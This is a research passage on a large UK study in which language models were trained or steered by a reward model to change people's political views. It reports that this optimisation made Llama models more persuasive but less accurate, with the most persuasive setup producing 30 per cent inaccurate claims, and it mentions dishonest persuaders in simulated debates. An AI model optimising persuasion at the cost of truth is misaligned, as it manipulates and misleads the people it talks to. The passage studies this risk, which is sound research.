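Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to persuade and tested them on people, but the training data also came from people. The three experiments involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

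The researchers used 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o to build a *reward model*, a version of GPT-4o that predicts how much a reply would change a person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Unlike reinforcement learning, this selection doesn't change the persuader's parameters. The researchers also trained open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment.

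The table shows the effects on two Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, compared with the same models without the method.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

The models' original effect was 7.3 points, so the reward model made them about a third more persuasive. With it, the small Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model added only about 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of models that large companies had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' 12 drafts may have been too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

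Human reactions can therefore help predict which reply will persuade, even though the reward model had to judge small differences between drafts. Imitation did little for persuasion here or in ToMAP's simulated debates. Comparing possible replies seems to help more than copying conversations that happened to go well.

The loss of accuracy also shows that unrealistic audiences aren't the only cause of dishonesty. The reward model was trained on data from real people, but it predicted only how their opinions would change, so it was not trained to favour true replies. With it, the Llama models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, and a slightly larger share of their claims were inaccurate. The decline was far smaller than in the simulated courtroom. That could be because people are better judges than simulated jurors, but the courtroom persuaders also had fewer real facts to use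 and went through full reinforcement learning.

A system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training method would move people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. In these conditions, models made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent across all conditions.

These results don't settle whether a simulated audience could replace the human data. The reward model is also a kind of simulated audience, but it learned from measured changes in people's opinions, whereas most simulated persuadees are only prompted to react. Its task was also easier than a persuadee's in reinforcement learning. It only had to help choose the best of 12 ordinary drafts from the persuader, whereas reinforcement learning can lead the persuader to write messages unlike any in the human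 data.

The same design could test a simulated audience at moderate cost. Researchers could select from the 12 drafts using a simulated persuadee in one group of conversations, the human-trained reward model in a second, and random choice in a third. If people's views shifted equally in the first two groups, and more than in the third, simulated reactions would be good enough for choosing replies. If the simulated persuadee did no better than chance, a persuader trained on its reactions would be unlikely to get better at persuading people. Even if the simulated persuadee did well, reinforcement learning would need a separate test.
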